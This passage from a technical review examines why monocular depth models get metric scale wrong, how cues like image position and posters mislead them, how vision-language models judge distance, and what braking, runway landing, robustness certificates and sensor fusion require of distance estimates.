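| Estimate with a structure error | 10 m | 30 m | 30 m | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |

Both estimates are failures, but a single factor repairs only the first.

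The 18 evaluations produced 15,085 failures. The structure was intact in 78.8% of them, meaning at least 90% of the pixels were right after the correction. The correction rescued 98.3% of all failures, including many whose structure was still partly wrong.

The criterion favours this result, because a scale error of more than 25% makes every pixel wrong, whereas a structure error has to spoil half of the pixels before the photograph counts as a failure. Jiang and colleagues therefore also split the error in the logarithm of distance into two parts, a method that needs no threshold. On the failed photographs, the overall scale accounted for 93% of that error.

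The correction is also idealized, because it uses the true distance at every measured pixel. A user with one known length could at best match it, and would do worse wherever the structure is wrong. On DDAD's driving scenes, only 52% of failures had intact structure, compared with 95% on KITTI. DepthVLM is the exception among the models, with intact structure in 17% of its failures.

Some scale errors are also easier to fix than others. On DIODE, Metric3D v2 had an average δ₁ of only 0.02, but its s* was almost always close to 0.68, so one fixed multiplier would correct its estimates for nearly the whole collection. MoGe-2 had almost no average error on DIODE but still failed on 19.1% of the photographs. It placed some scenes too close and others too far away, and no fixed multiplier can correct both.

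### Photographs that most models get wrong

When all 11 models had the true intrinsics, at least six of them failed on each of 387 photographs. These are 8.8% of the photographs but account for 42% of the failures. Of the 387 photographs, 218 come from HAMMER, 157 from DIODE and none from KITTI.

The shared failures also account for 38% to 46% of the total δ₁ error of the six best models. This figure is partly circular because those models helped select the photographs. When Jiang and colleagues selected hard photographs for each model using only unrelated models, the share was still 34% to 40%. The same number of photographs chosen at random from the same collections accounted for 14% to 18%.

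Difficult scenes only partly explain why the models fail together, because even within a single scene they tended to fail on the same photographs. The correlation between two models' failures was about 0.23 on both HAMMER and DIODE, and it fell to about zero when the researchers shuffled each model's failures within each scene.

Some of the models are closely related, however. Four of them use the same procedure to solve for the offset in a point map. If we count families of models instead of individual models, 206 of HAMMER's 218 shared failures remain, but only 95 of DIODE's 157 do. The photographs are also related, since 90% of the shared failures come from nine recorded scenes.

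### Empty tables, added objects and posters

In six of HAMMER's seven scenes, a robot arm moved a camera along the same path twice, once with objects on the table and once with the table empty. Of HAMMER's 218 shared failures, 169 are photographs of an empty table. Nearly all the failing models overestimated the distances in these photographs. On the ten HAMMER photographs where all 11 models failed, MoGe-2's distances were 1.6 to 4.0 times too large.

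The two passes can be compared directly because they share the same viewpoint and background. Over 371 pairs of photographs, the average failure rate was 49% with an empty table and 30% with objects. Adding objects reduced the average scale error for 10 of the 11 models. The evidence is limited to six scenes, but the models improved on average in five of them, and a test that treats each scene as one observation gives p = 0.03.

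The objects changed the estimates for the whole room. The result was almost the same when the researchers measured the scale only on background pixels visible in both photographs.

The experiment can't confirm that the models recognised an object, such as a cup, and used its usual size, because objects also add edges and texture. This explanation is also doubtful because the objects reduced every model's distance estimates, by 11% to 19%. A reduction helps a model that places the table too far away, but the canonical-camera version of MetricAnything already placed it too close, so its error grew.

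The same model was right about 154 of the 165 HAMMER photographs on which nine or more models failed, but this success is misleading. It is the only model that underestimates distances on HAMMER, so its usual error offset whatever caused the others to fail.

Flat printed patterns were associated with errors in the opposite direction. Jiang and colleagues used eight recordings of a board from TUM RGB-D, an older collection. The board is flat or zigzag, plain or covered with printed material, and about 1 or 2 metres from the camera. On the four recordings with printed patterns, all 11 models underestimated the distance, typically by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, so a board 2 metres away would be estimated at roughly 1 metre.

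The models recovered the structure almost perfectly in these recordings, so a test that corrects the scale before scoring would not have detected the error. The camera did not cause the error, since the same models did well on an office filmed with it. But the plain and printed boards appear in separate recordings with different camera movements, so the comparison shows only an association. Proving that the posters caused the error would require photographing the same board from the same place with and without them.

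A poster is a poor guide to scale because it can show objects at any size. The researchers don't explain why the models underestimate distances.

### True intrinsics and larger models

Supplying the true intrinsics lowered the failure rate of every model that could run without them, as the first table shows. Even Depth Pro improved, although the true focal length had increased its scale error in the digital-zoom study's test on ordinary photographs. Structure stayed the same or became slightly worse. On HAMMER, the point-map models had almost no average scale error without the intrinsics, but with them, their distances were about 20% too large.

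Liu and colleagues attribute much of FoundationGeo's remaining error to focal lengths that were rare in training. The model gets 90% to 95% of pixels right on NYUv2, KITTI and iBims-1, whose focal lengths were common in its 10.2 million training images. It gets 70% to 75% right on DDAD, ETH3D, HAMMER and DIODE. Most focal lengths in those four datasets lie between about 1,000 and 1,373 pixels, a range the training images barely covered.

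The collections differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone is weak evidence. The rendered images described earlier are a better test because the two sets differed only in focal length. Images with a fixed focal length of 1,320 pixels, inside the missing range, raised accuracy on DDAD from 69.6% to 71.7%, and images with varied focal lengths raised it to 74.7%. Adding the varied images to the training data also raised MoGe-2's average accuracy from 76.8% to 79.0%.

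Jiang and colleagues tested part of this explanation with Depth Anything 3 and UniK3D, which use the true focal length directly when they estimate distance. On the HAMMER photographs where most unrelated models failed, both models failed 91% of the time, compared with 9% and 27% on the other HAMMER photographs. A wrong estimate of the focal length can't have caused these failures, but a shortage of similar focal lengths in training could have, since the test didn't vary the training data.

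Larger models usually estimate scale more accurately, but they still fail on many photographs. In four of the five model families that come in several sizes, the average scale error was 18% to 47% lower for the largest model than for the smallest; MoGe-3 was the exception. Even at its largest available size and with the true camera intrinsics, every model failed on at least 8.0% of all photographs, 16.3% of those in DIODE and 23.9% of those in HAMMER.

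The study has further limits. Its photographs and procedure follow MoGe-2's own evaluation, which may favour the MoGe family, and five of the models had trained on DDAD. The researchers also accepted the published distance measurements without checking them. Most importantly, they measured where the models get scale wrong but did not look inside them to see which cues caused the errors.

### Position in the image as a cue

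To find out which cues a network uses, one can change them separately. van Dijk and de Croon did this in 2019 with four networks for driving scenes. Besides apparent size, such a network can use the point where a car touches the road:

Z = fY/(y − y_h)

Y is the camera's height above the road, y is the vertical position of the contact point in the image, and y_h is the position of the horizon. This method doesn't need the car's true size, so it would give the right distance even for a half-size model car, as long as the car is on a flat road.

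In one experiment, researchers cut cars out of photographs and pasted them into others as if they were at up to three times their original distance. When they shrank a car and moved it up towards the horizon, three of the four networks tested estimated its distance well. When they moved it up without shrinking it, all four still gave roughly the right distance, but when they only shrank it, none of the estimates changed.

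Relying on vertical position makes a network sensitive to the camera's tilt. Van Dijk and de Croon cropped the photographs at different heights to imitate a tilt of 2 or 3 degrees. All four networks detected the change but underestimated it. In an earlier version of the paper, van Dijk and de Croon reported that the depth maps from one of the networks, MonoDepth, reflected about 71% of the shift.

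In the earlier example of a point on the road 50 metres away, a network that corrected for 71% of a 1-degree tilt would leave an error of about 5 pixels instead of 17. It would place the point at about 41 or 63 metres instead of 29 or 183.

The contact point also has to be visible to the network. MonoDepth missed a fridge and a dog pasted onto the road and showed flat road in their place. Adding a dark shadow underneath, like the one under most cars, made the dog and the lower part of the fridge appear in the depth map.

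These networks are old and were all trained on one type of scene, captured by a camera fixed to a car, so the result doesn't show that current models work the same way. In Noor and Arifin's zoom test, several newer models predicted shorter distances when a scene was enlarged. This suggests that these models rely more on apparent size, though zooming also changes an object's position in the image.

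### Detectors on a higher or lower camera

A camera on a lorry is higher than one on a car. Raising the camera leaves distances along the road unchanged but moves objects down in the image, so a network trained at one camera height can underestimate their distance. In *CHARM3R*, Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on detectors that draw a three-dimensional box around each car from a single image.

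The detectors were trained on simulated street scenes viewed from the height of a car's camera, then tested with the camera 0.70 metres lower and 0.76 metres higher. One of them, DEVIANT, has convolutions designed to respond predictably when an object moves nearer or farther. The scores below are average precision, which accounts for both missed cars and false alarms. A predicted box counts as correct only if the volume it shares with the true box is at least 70% of their combined volume.

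| Detector | 0.70 m lower (%) | Training height (%) | 0.76 m higher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUP Net, an ordinary convolutional detector | 9.5 | 53.8 | 7.2 |
| DEVIANT | 8.6 | 50.2 | 6.3 |
| GUP Net with CHARM3R | 19.5 | 55.7 | 27.3 |
| DEVIANT with CHARM3R | 17.1 | 48.7 | 26.2 |
| GUP Net trained at the test height | 71.0 | 53.8 | 62.3 |
| DEVIANT trained at the test height | 72.0 | 50.2 | 62.6 |

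Depth equivariance did not protect against a change in camera height, which shifts objects in the image instead of resizing them. When the camera rises by 0.76 metres, a car 10 metres away moves down by 76 pixels at a focal length of 1,000 pixels, while one 50 metres away moves down by only 15. Undoing this shift requires knowing the distance at each pixel, which is what the detector is meant to estimate. UniDrive, a method that shifts the image as if everything were 50 metres away, left GUP Net's scores almost as low as before, at 10.7% and 5.5%.

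Most of the drop in scores came from errors in estimated depth. When Kumar and colleagues replaced GUP Net's estimated depths with the true ones, its scores at the two new heights rose to 34.8% and 39.0%. Correcting the box sizes made almost no difference.

The average depth errors were modest. Cars were placed 0.53 metres too far away with the low camera and 0.63 metres too close with the high one. These errors lowered scores so much because the overlap rule is strict. If a car is 4.5 metres long and faces the camera, a depth error of 0.8 metres is enough to disqualify an otherwise perfect box. With a looser requirement of 50% overlap, GUP Net's score fell from 76.5% to about 41% at both camera heights.

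The errors also suggest that vertical position was not the only cue. A program that used only vertical position, with the camera height set to 1.2 metres instead of the true 1.96, would place every car at 61% of its real distance.

CHARM3R averages the network's depth estimate with one calculated from the camera's known height and the point where the car touches the ground. The two estimates tend to err in opposite directions when the camera's height changes. Kumar and colleagues offer a proof of this, but for the calculated depth it drops a term that would cancel the error exactly if the contact point were right. The measurements are better evidence, since a detector using only the calculated depth placed cars 0.80 metres too close from the low camera and 0.55 metres too far from the high one.

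Averaging reduced the mean error to less than 0.1 metres, yet the scores stayed far below those of detectors trained at the right height. As with MoGe-2 on DIODE, large errors in both directions can cancel out to give an average near zero. The tests varied only the camera's height and used only simulated streets, so they don't show how these detectors respond to a tilted camera.

### Vision-language models

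Vision-language models also judge distance by an object's position and size in the image when these cues are misleading. Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, asked 11 models which of two objects was closer, so guessing would score 50%. In some rendered scenes, the closer object was also larger and lower in the image, as it usually is in photographs. In others, the farther object looked larger or was lower. They also collected real photographs with the same conflicts.

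| Model | Rendered, cues agree (%) | Rendered, size misleads (%) | Rendered, position misleads (%) | Photos, cues agree (%) | Photos, size misleads (%) | Photos, position misleads (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 94.4 | 50.2 | 42.8 | 89.2 | 77.5 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.2 | 34.6 | 45.0 | 89.2 | 75.6 | 69.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 98.6 | 42.0 | 7.4 | 86.2 | 53.1 | 46.5 |
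| InternVL3-38B | 98.4 | 39.0 | 24.2 | 87.5 | 70.8 | 63.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.6 | 32.6 | 46.8 | 86.9 | 64.1 | 52.8 |

Position was the stronger cue for eight of the 11 models, and it is also the more reliable one. In the real photographs, the lower object was closer in 76% of pairs that differed clearly in vertical position, while the larger object was closer in only 58% of pairs that differed clearly in apparent size.

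When position misled Qwen3-VL-8B in the rendered scenes, its visual features still contained the information needed to answer correctly. A linear readout of those features found the closer object 99% of the time. When Zou and Marttinen strengthened this signal, without using the correct answer, the model's accuracy rose from 42.8% to 71.4%. The method made Gemma-4-31B less accurate on real photographs, so it is not a general remedy.

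Choosing the closer object doesn't require estimating distances in metres. In *Ill-Posed by Design*, Meivar, Perek and colleagues (2026) asked 331 questions about the real sizes of objects they had measured with a tape, such as the height of a microwave. Answers within 10% of the true size counted as correct. The best of 12 models with downloadable weights scored 30.8%. ChatGPT 5.5 scored 36.9% without seeing the photographs, and a person who saw them scored 39.3%.

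On a larger set covering nine kinds of everyday object, the best model with images scored 43.6%, compared with 32.4% for ChatGPT without images. The images therefore help, mainly by showing what the object is. When the researchers showed a different object from the same photograph but kept the question the same, accuracy fell reliably for eight of the 12 models, by up to 20 points.

Enlarging the object didn't change any model's typical answer. This invariance is correct, but it didn't make the answers accurate. Bending the straight lines in the photograph, which disturbs perspective, reliably reduced only one model's accuracy. This suggests the other models made little use of perspective, although the distortion was moderate.

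*Consistent Yet Wrong* (Bhat and Yamasaki, 2026) asked models for the distance in metres between two marked objects seen from up to ten viewpoints. The correct answer is the same from every viewpoint. Many of the models gave stable but wrong answers, with average errors of 6.2 metres for InternVL3-8B and 7.5 metres for SpatialRGPT, a model trained for spatial questions. ZoeDepth, an older depth model, had an average error of 4.6 metres. On outdoor driving scenes, its error was 8.1 metres, compared with 16.6 metres for Qwen2-VL-7B.

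Most of those models are several generations old, but newer mid-sized ones have similar trouble. In *CityToolVQA* (2026), a test on city scenes viewed from low altitude, Qwen3.8-27B chose the right clock direction to an object 52.9% of the time. It scored 6.7% on distances between objects and 8.9% on their sizes.

Measuring tools help considerably with distances. Grange and Glantz (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Measuring*, connected a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to an object detector, a metric depth model and programs that calculate distances and sizes. Its score for distances in metres rose from 0.46 to 0.74, where 1 is perfect. For sizes, the tools scored 0.97 when they received the true boxes around objects, but only 0.61 with the best real detector, barely better than the model without tools. Most of the remaining error came from the detector, and little came from the language model.

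## What braking, landing and other safety decisions require

An error in estimated distance matters only for decisions that depend on distance. A program can warn a driver about a pedestrian in the road without measuring any lengths, but it needs the distance in metres to decide how hard to brake. Several other useful quantities give more information than detection alone but less than a distance in metres.

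| Quantity | Question it answers | Geometry required |
|---|---|---|
| Presence and class | Is there a pedestrian in the road? | No lengths |
| Order in depth | Is the pedestrian closer than the parked van? | The order of the distances |
| Time to contact | How soon will the car reach the van at its present speed? | Distance divided by closing speed |
| Clearance | Will the car fit between the van and the kerb? | The width of the gap compared with the width of the car |
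| Stopping distance | Can the car stop before it reaches the van? | Metres and metres per second |

Judging whether a car fits through a gap requires knowing the distance to the gap, because the camera measures the gap in pixels and the car's width is known in metres. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a gap 40 pixels wide in the image is 2 metres wide if it is 50 metres away and 1.6 metres wide if it is 40 metres away. A car 1.8 metres wide fits through the 2-metre gap but not the 1.6-metre one, so a system that overestimates the 40-metre distance by 25% will wrongly conclude that the car fits.

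### Time to contact

Time to contact is the time left until the camera reaches an obstacle if the closing speed v stays constant. Under the pinhole relation h = fH/Z, an obstacle's image grows at the rate hv/Z as its distance Z shrinks. Dividing the image's size by its rate of growth therefore gives

h / (rate of growth of h) = Z/v

The focal length f and the true height H have cancelled. With two frames taken Δt apart, in which the image grows from h₁ to h₂, the time left at the second frame is

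h₁Δt / (h₂ − h₁)

If an obstacle's image grows from 50 to 52 pixels in 0.1 seconds, the obstacle is 50 × 0.1/2 = 2.5 seconds away. At a focal length of 1,000 pixels, it could be a van 2.6 metres tall, approaching from 52 metres to 50 at 20 metres per second. It could also be a half-size model of the van, approaching from 26 metres to 25 at 10 metres per second. The time to contact is 2.5 seconds in both cases.

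*Traffic and the visual perception of space* (2009) credits a paper by Lee with the idea that people judge the time to a collision from how quickly an object's image expands on the retina. *Biologically Inspired Collision Avoidance Without Distance Information* (2021) states that most invertebrates steer and evade threats using cues that a single eye can provide.

A depth model with an unknown scale can also give the time to contact if the scale stays the same from frame to frame. If the model doubles both of the van's distances, from 52 and 50 metres to 104 and 100, the closing speed also doubles and the estimate is still 2.5 seconds. If it instead adds 10 metres to each distance, the estimate becomes 3 seconds. A scale that drifts between frames can cause a larger error. If only the second distance is 2% too large, the van seems to have moved from 52 metres to 51, and the estimate becomes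 5.1 seconds.

Measuring growth directly is also error-prone. A one-pixel error in the second frame changes an estimate of 2.5 seconds to 1.7 or 5. Waiting 0.5 seconds between frames narrows the range to 2.3 to 2.8 seconds, but uses up time in which the car could be braking. *Time-to-Collision Based Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance Using Pretrained Vision Models for Robots* (2026) identifies camera rotation as another problem, because pixels move in a way that mimics expansion when a robot pitches or turns. Its method therefore estimates distances with the depth model UniDepth and divides each one by the speed along the camera's line of sight.

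The formula assumes a constant closing speed. If a car is 25 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second, the formula gives a time to contact of 2.5 seconds. But if the car in front is braking at 4 m/s², they will meet after only 1.8 seconds, unless the front car stops before then. Two cars travelling 1 metre apart at the same speed have an infinite time to contact, although the gap is dangerous.

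### Where braking needs metres

A car that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v stops after v²/2a metres. To stop within a distance Z, it must therefore brake at

a = v²/2Z

At 20 metres per second and 50 metres from the parked van, the car must brake at 400/100 = 4 m/s² to stop in time. If the system overestimates the distance by 25%, it calculates 400/125 = 3.2 m/s². A car that kept braking at this rate would hit the van at 8.9 metres per second, or 32 kilometres per hour. An error just below 25% would still count as correct in δ₁, the usual score for depth models.

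A real system would keep updating its estimate, but if every estimate is 25% too long, the car brakes too gently on the approach and must brake harder at the end. With 1 metre left, it would still be travelling at 4.2 metres per second and would need to brake at 8.7 m/s² to avoid a collision.

Time to contact can expose this mistake without any metres. While a car brakes at a rate a towards a stationary obstacle, its time to contact changes at the rate

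aZ/v² − 1

If the braking is just sufficient, aZ/v² is one half, so the time to contact falls by half a second per second. In the example, braking at 3.2 m/s² makes it fall by 0.6 seconds per second, which is too fast. The system could then brake harder, although this rate is even more difficult to measure accurately than the time to contact.

Working out whether the brakes are strong enough still requires metres. Substituting the time to contact into the braking formula gives a required deceleration of a = v/(2 × time to contact), where v is the car's speed. At 2.5 seconds, the car approaching the van at 20 metres per second must brake at 4 m/s², while a car approaching the half-size model at 10 metres per second needs only 2 m/s². The images are identical in both cases, so the speed must come from another source.

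For a stationary obstacle, the closing speed can be measured from the wheels. Multiplying a wheel speed of 20 metres per second by 2.5 seconds gives the correct distance of 50 metres. For a moving obstacle, the wheels do not give the closing speed. The table shows three obstacles whose images all grow from 50 to 52 pixels in 0.1 seconds.

| Obstacle | True height | Closing speed | True distance | Wheel speed × time to contact |
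|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked van | 2.6 m | 20 m/s | 50 m | 50 m |
| Low car driving away at 10 m/s | 1.3 m | 10 m/s | 25 m | 50 m |
| Lorry approaching at 10 m/s | 3.9 m | 30 m/s | 75 m | 50 m |

To tell these apart, a system with one camera needs another source of scale, such as the usual height of a car or the camera's height above the road.

### The Cruise collision of March 2023

A vehicle can measure an obstacle's distance accurately and still hit it if it wrongly predicts how the obstacle will move. On 23 March 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, then part of General Motors, ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco, which had two rigid sections joined by a flexible one. Autoblog (2023) put the car's speed at about 10 miles per hour, and Cruise said no one was hurt (KSAT, *GM Cruise recalls 300 robotaxis after crash involving bus*, 2023).

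Cruise explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. The car's software detected both sections of the bus as it pulled out from a stop. As the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section hid the front one. The bus then slowed, but the software calculated that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it, so the car began braking too late.

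The report attributes the collision to this prediction, not to a failure to recognise the bus or measure its distance. The software sensibly modelled the bus as two connected parts, but it relied on the part that was out of sight. The fault came from a software release in January 2023, and Cruise updated all 300 affected vehicles two days after the collision.

### Certificates for image rotation and scaling

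Testing a network on a thousand rotated copies of an image leaves all the angles in between unchecked. A certificate of robustness covers every angle in a range. It proves that

f_c(T_θ x) > f_i(T_θ x) for every angle θ in the range and every wrong label i

where T_θ rotates the image x, f_c is the network's score for the correct label and f_i is its score for label i.

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, present a program called Super-DeepG that produces such proofs for rotation, scaling, shearing and shifts. For rotation, it works as follows:

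1. It rotates the image to several sample angles and records each pixel's value. For each pixel, it finds one straight line that lies below all the samples and another that lies above them.
2. It calculates a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the gap between the pixel's value and each line can change with the angle.
3. It divides the range into small intervals, measures the gap at the middle of each, and moves the lines outwards far enough to cover any value between these points.
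4. A separate verification program carries the limits through the network's layers, which gives a lowest and highest possible score for each label. The image is certified if the lowest score for the correct label is above the highest score for every other label.

For example, suppose the range is 1 degree, divided into ten equal intervals, and the Lipschitz constant is 0.2 per degree. Every angle is then within 0.05 degrees of a midpoint. If the pixel's value is on or above the lower line at all ten midpoints, it cannot be more than 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 below the line anywhere. Lowering the line by 0.01 makes it a valid limit for the whole range.

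On 100 handwritten digits, the program certified 98% for rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, which was every digit the network classified correctly when upright. On CIFAR-10's small photographs, it certified 65% for rotations of up to 10 degrees, compared with 74% classified correctly when unrotated. For a small range of scalings, it certified 75%, compared with 79% classified correctly when unscaled. On Tiny ImageNet, which has more varied photographs, it certified only 18% for rotations of up to 5 degrees.

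An image without a certificate may still be safe. The limits treat each pixel separately, so they also allow combinations of pixel values that no rotation could produce, and the network may fail only on those. Dividing the range of angles into smaller pieces reduces the problem. Super-DeepG certified 86% of the digits with 6-degree pieces and 98% with 1-degree pieces.

Another method, randomized smoothing, classifies many randomly transformed copies of an image and takes the most common label. *TSS* (2020) first estimates from samples how often the leading labels occur, then calculates how large a transformation would have to be to change the most common one. The result holds with high statistical confidence, not certainty. Rotating a grid of pixels twice does not give exactly the same image as rotating it once by the total angle, and Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) had to allow for this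 difference in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*.

### Certificates for camera motion

A moving camera is harder to cover, because the change in the image depends on the shape of the scene. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, avoid this problem by assuming that the scene is flat, like a traffic sign or a runway. Two views of a flat surface are related by a homography, which is another name for a projective transformation. Its matrix is

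K (R − tnᵀ/d) K⁻¹

K contains the camera's intrinsics, R is the camera's rotation and t is its translation. The vector n is perpendicular to the surface, and d is the distance to the surface. The program can use this formula to calculate every pixel's value for a given camera movement, so it can set limits on the pixel values much as Super-DeepG does.

The formula contains the movement t and the distance d only as the ratio t/d, so a certificate for "10 centimetres" depends on knowing the distance. For a sign ten times as large and ten times as far away, the same proof covers a movement of 1 metre. If the camera only rotates, t is zero, and the formula holds for a scene of any shape.

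The researchers tested networks from a verification competition on 100 images from each of three datasets, including GTSRB, which contains traffic signs. The table gives the percentage of images certified for each movement.

| Camera movement | Digits (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) | GTSRB (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, up to 5° | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch, up to 5° | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw, up to 5° | 25 | 7 | 0 |
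| Forwards, up to 1 m | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Sideways, up to 1 m | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Vertically, up to 1 m | 53 | 24 | 0 |

Roll turns the image in its own plane, and under the study's assumptions a sideways movement only shears it. Pitch and yaw add perspective effects, which augmentation rarely includes, and the certified shares for them were much lower. The zeros for traffic signs are partly due to the difficulty of the proofs, since 178 of the calculations ran out of time.

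Durand and colleagues also tested a classifier that reports whether a runway is visible, to help a pilot decide whether to continue an approach. They certified 16% of the test images for movements of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of 1 degree. Nobody had trained this network for robustness, so these figures are not the limit of what such a classifier could achieve.

When the scene is not flat, the proofs need a detailed three-dimensional model of it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark of this kind, with indoor scenes and images of only 32 × 56 pixels. Its example movements are 0.00025 degrees and 0.01 millimetres, the distance a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers in half a microsecond.

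### Bounding the error of a distance

All these certificates concern labels. A network could label the van correctly in every image while its distance estimate varied between 30 and 100 metres. A guarantee about distance needs its own inequality:

|Ẑ(T_θ x) − Z(θ)| ≤ ε for every θ in the range

Ẑ is the estimated distance, Z(θ) is the true distance after the change, and ε is the largest acceptable error. Z(θ) stays the same if θ describes a change in lighting, and falls if θ describes a movement towards the van.

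Proving that the estimate is stable is not enough either. For a change that leaves the true distance Z alone, the error has two parts:

|Ẑ(T_θ x) − Z| ≤ |Ẑ(T_θ x) − Ẑ(x)| + |Ẑ(x) − Z|

The middle term is the change in the estimate, and the last is the error on the original image. If the system places the van at 62.5 metres when it is actually at 50, and a certificate limits the change to 1 metre, the error could still be 13.5 metres.

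With a proven limit ε on the error, a system can brake for the worst case. If the estimated distance to the van is 50 metres and ε is 10 metres, the van may be only 40 metres away, so a car travelling at 20 metres per second should brake at 20²/(2 × 40) = 5 m/s².

*Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2024) develops a certificate of this type for pose (position and orientation). The system finds 23 known points on a parked aircraft in an overhead photograph and calculates the aircraft's pose from them. The user sets the largest acceptable errors in pose. The method converts these into a pixel tolerance for each point, then checks that no point's error can exceed its tolerance.

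The conversion assumes that small errors in the points have a proportional effect on the pose. This is only approximately true, so Luo and colleagues shrink the tolerances as a precaution. The certificate covers blends of the original image with altered versions of it, such as brighter or blurred ones, but not camera movement. It also gives each point an independent tolerance. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) checks all the points together, so it can accept errors that would partly cancel in the final pose.

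### Landing by camera

A runway is an unusually good target for measuring distance, because surveyors have recorded the positions of its corners in metres. A vision-based landing system finds the corners in the image and searches for the aircraft position p and rotation R that best explain them:

minimise Σᵢ ‖yᵢ − project(ξᵢ, p, R)‖²

Here yᵢ is the position of corner i in the image, ξᵢ is its surveyed position, and "project" calculates where the corner would appear from a given pose. The survey supplies the scale, so the network does not have to estimate it.

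The result is still sensitive to small errors. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a runway 45 metres wide and 3,000 metres away is 15 pixels wide in the image. If the system estimated distance from the width alone, a one-pixel error would change the estimate to about 2,800 or 3,200 metres.

In *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, Theau and Ducoffe (2026) measured the errors of one such system on 1,000 runway images from the LARDv2 collection. The median error was 201 metres, or 5.9% of the distance. When they supplied the true positions of the corners, the median error was still 70 metres, so the corner detector was not the only source of error.

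They then looked for combinations of roll and contrast that would make the system fail. Their condition for a safe system has the same form as the distance inequality:

max over θ of ‖ŷ(θ) − y‖ ≤ ε

where y is the aircraft's true position and ŷ(θ) is the estimate after the change θ. They set ε to 1,000 metres, which is far too loose for an actual landing, and counted a missed runway as an error of 5,000 metres.

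Their search divides the range of possible changes into boxes and concentrates on those that could contain the worst case. With roll limited to 10 degrees and moderate changes in contrast, it pushed the median error past 1,000 metres in 2 seconds per image. A search that followed the gradient, the direction in which the error grows fastest, stalled at about 500 metres. A developer who used only the gradient search would therefore overestimate the system's safety. For images taken from under 2,600 metres, allowing about 15 degrees of roll was enough to make 90% fail, compared with about 30 degrees for images taken from farther away.

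Close to the runway, the nearest corners also move out of the picture. Fritsch, Rügamer and Klushyn (2026), in *Keyline Detection with YOLO*, trained a network to find the runway's edges and centreline as well, because part of a line usually remains visible. In their training images, 94% of the lines were visible on average, compared with 85% of the corners. They did not test whether the lines improve the estimated position. The left edge, right edge and centreline alone would not show how far along the runway the aircraft is, because three parallel lines look the same from any point along it.

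Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, added a check that works during flight. Their network predicts a position and an uncertainty for each corner. The system calculates the aircraft's pose, works out where the corners should appear from that pose, and rejects the pose if the mismatch with the predicted positions is too large given the uncertainties. They adapted the check from one that GPS receivers use to detect faulty satellite signals.

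Such a check catches only errors that are inconsistent with the runway's shape. Four corners provide eight coordinates, and the pose has six unknowns, so small errors in the coordinates can vary in six independent ways without causing a mismatch. If the stored runway were 10% too large in every direction, the corners would still fit perfectly, but every estimated distance would be 10% too long.

### What guidance asks for

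Durand and colleagues cite two aviation documents from 2024, a roadmap for AI safety assurance from the US Federal Aviation Administration and a concept paper on machine learning from its European counterpart, EASA. They follow the recommendations in these documents by choosing a low-criticality task, in which the network provides information and a pilot makes the decision.

According to Valentin and colleagues, proposals from regulators and industry include V-shaped and W-shaped development life cycles and requirements for handling uncertainty. In a V-shaped life cycle, engineers break the system's requirements into smaller ones, build the parts, and test each level against its requirements. The W-shaped version adds similar steps for the training data and the trained model. Valentin and colleagues also say that, in practice, a landing system must work on a wide range of images, run in real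 time, and monitor its own availability during flight.

Developers must also define the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. For a landing system, these might include the range of approach angles, weather and runway types. *LARD 2.0* (2026) concludes that earlier studies have shown that landing by camera alone is technically feasible, but that they rarely describe this domain in detail and often rely on private data or a single simulator.

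The international standard ISO 21448 covers road-vehicle hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as a perception system misjudging an unusual scene. The emergency braking rule that NHTSA issued in 2024 sets track tests in which a car must avoid touching a stopped, slower or braking vehicle ahead, and it leaves the choice of sensors to the manufacturer. A track test checks the whole process from image to brakes, but only for the obstacles and speeds it includes.

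### Cameras alone or cameras with ranging sensors

One argument for relying on cameras is that they record a lot, including road markings, traffic lights and brake lights, which are designed to be seen. People also drive without measuring distances by laser. Time to contact can be estimated without knowing the distance in metres, and a system that keeps measuring it can correct some of its errors in distance. Two cameras a known distance apart can supply the scale, at least at short range. Leaving out lidar and radar also makes a car cheaper and avoids having to decide which sensor to trust when they disagree.

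The case for adding a ranging sensor is that cameras are weakest at estimating scale, and a single good lidar or radar reading could correct much of the scale error that causes most depth-model failures. Radar also measures closing speed directly, from the reflected signal's change in frequency, so it can tell the parked van from the moving car and lorry in the earlier table.

A second depth network is a poor substitute for a ranging sensor, because depth models tend to fail on the same photographs. A ranging sensor has different weaknesses, and a misleading poster does not change the travel time of the sensor's signal.

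Combining sensors works only if each one's reported uncertainty is realistic. A common method weights each estimate by 1/σ², where σ is its typical error. Suppose a camera places the parked van at 62.5 metres with a σ of 10 metres, and radar places it at 50 metres with a σ of 0.5 metres. The combined estimate is 50.03 metres, so the camera's error has almost no effect. If the camera system wrongly reports a σ of 0.5 metres as well, the combined estimate is 56.25 metres, and the calculated braking falls from 4 to 3.6 m/s².

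In aviation, the camera often supplements other sensors. Theau and Ducoffe describe it as a backup for when GPS or the radio signals that guide a landing are jammed or unavailable. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) describes a system that feeds the camera's position estimate into a filter as an independent measurement, to be combined with data from other sensors. The camera's estimate is more trustworthy here than on a road because the runway has been surveyed, whereas the sizes of other vehicles are unknown.

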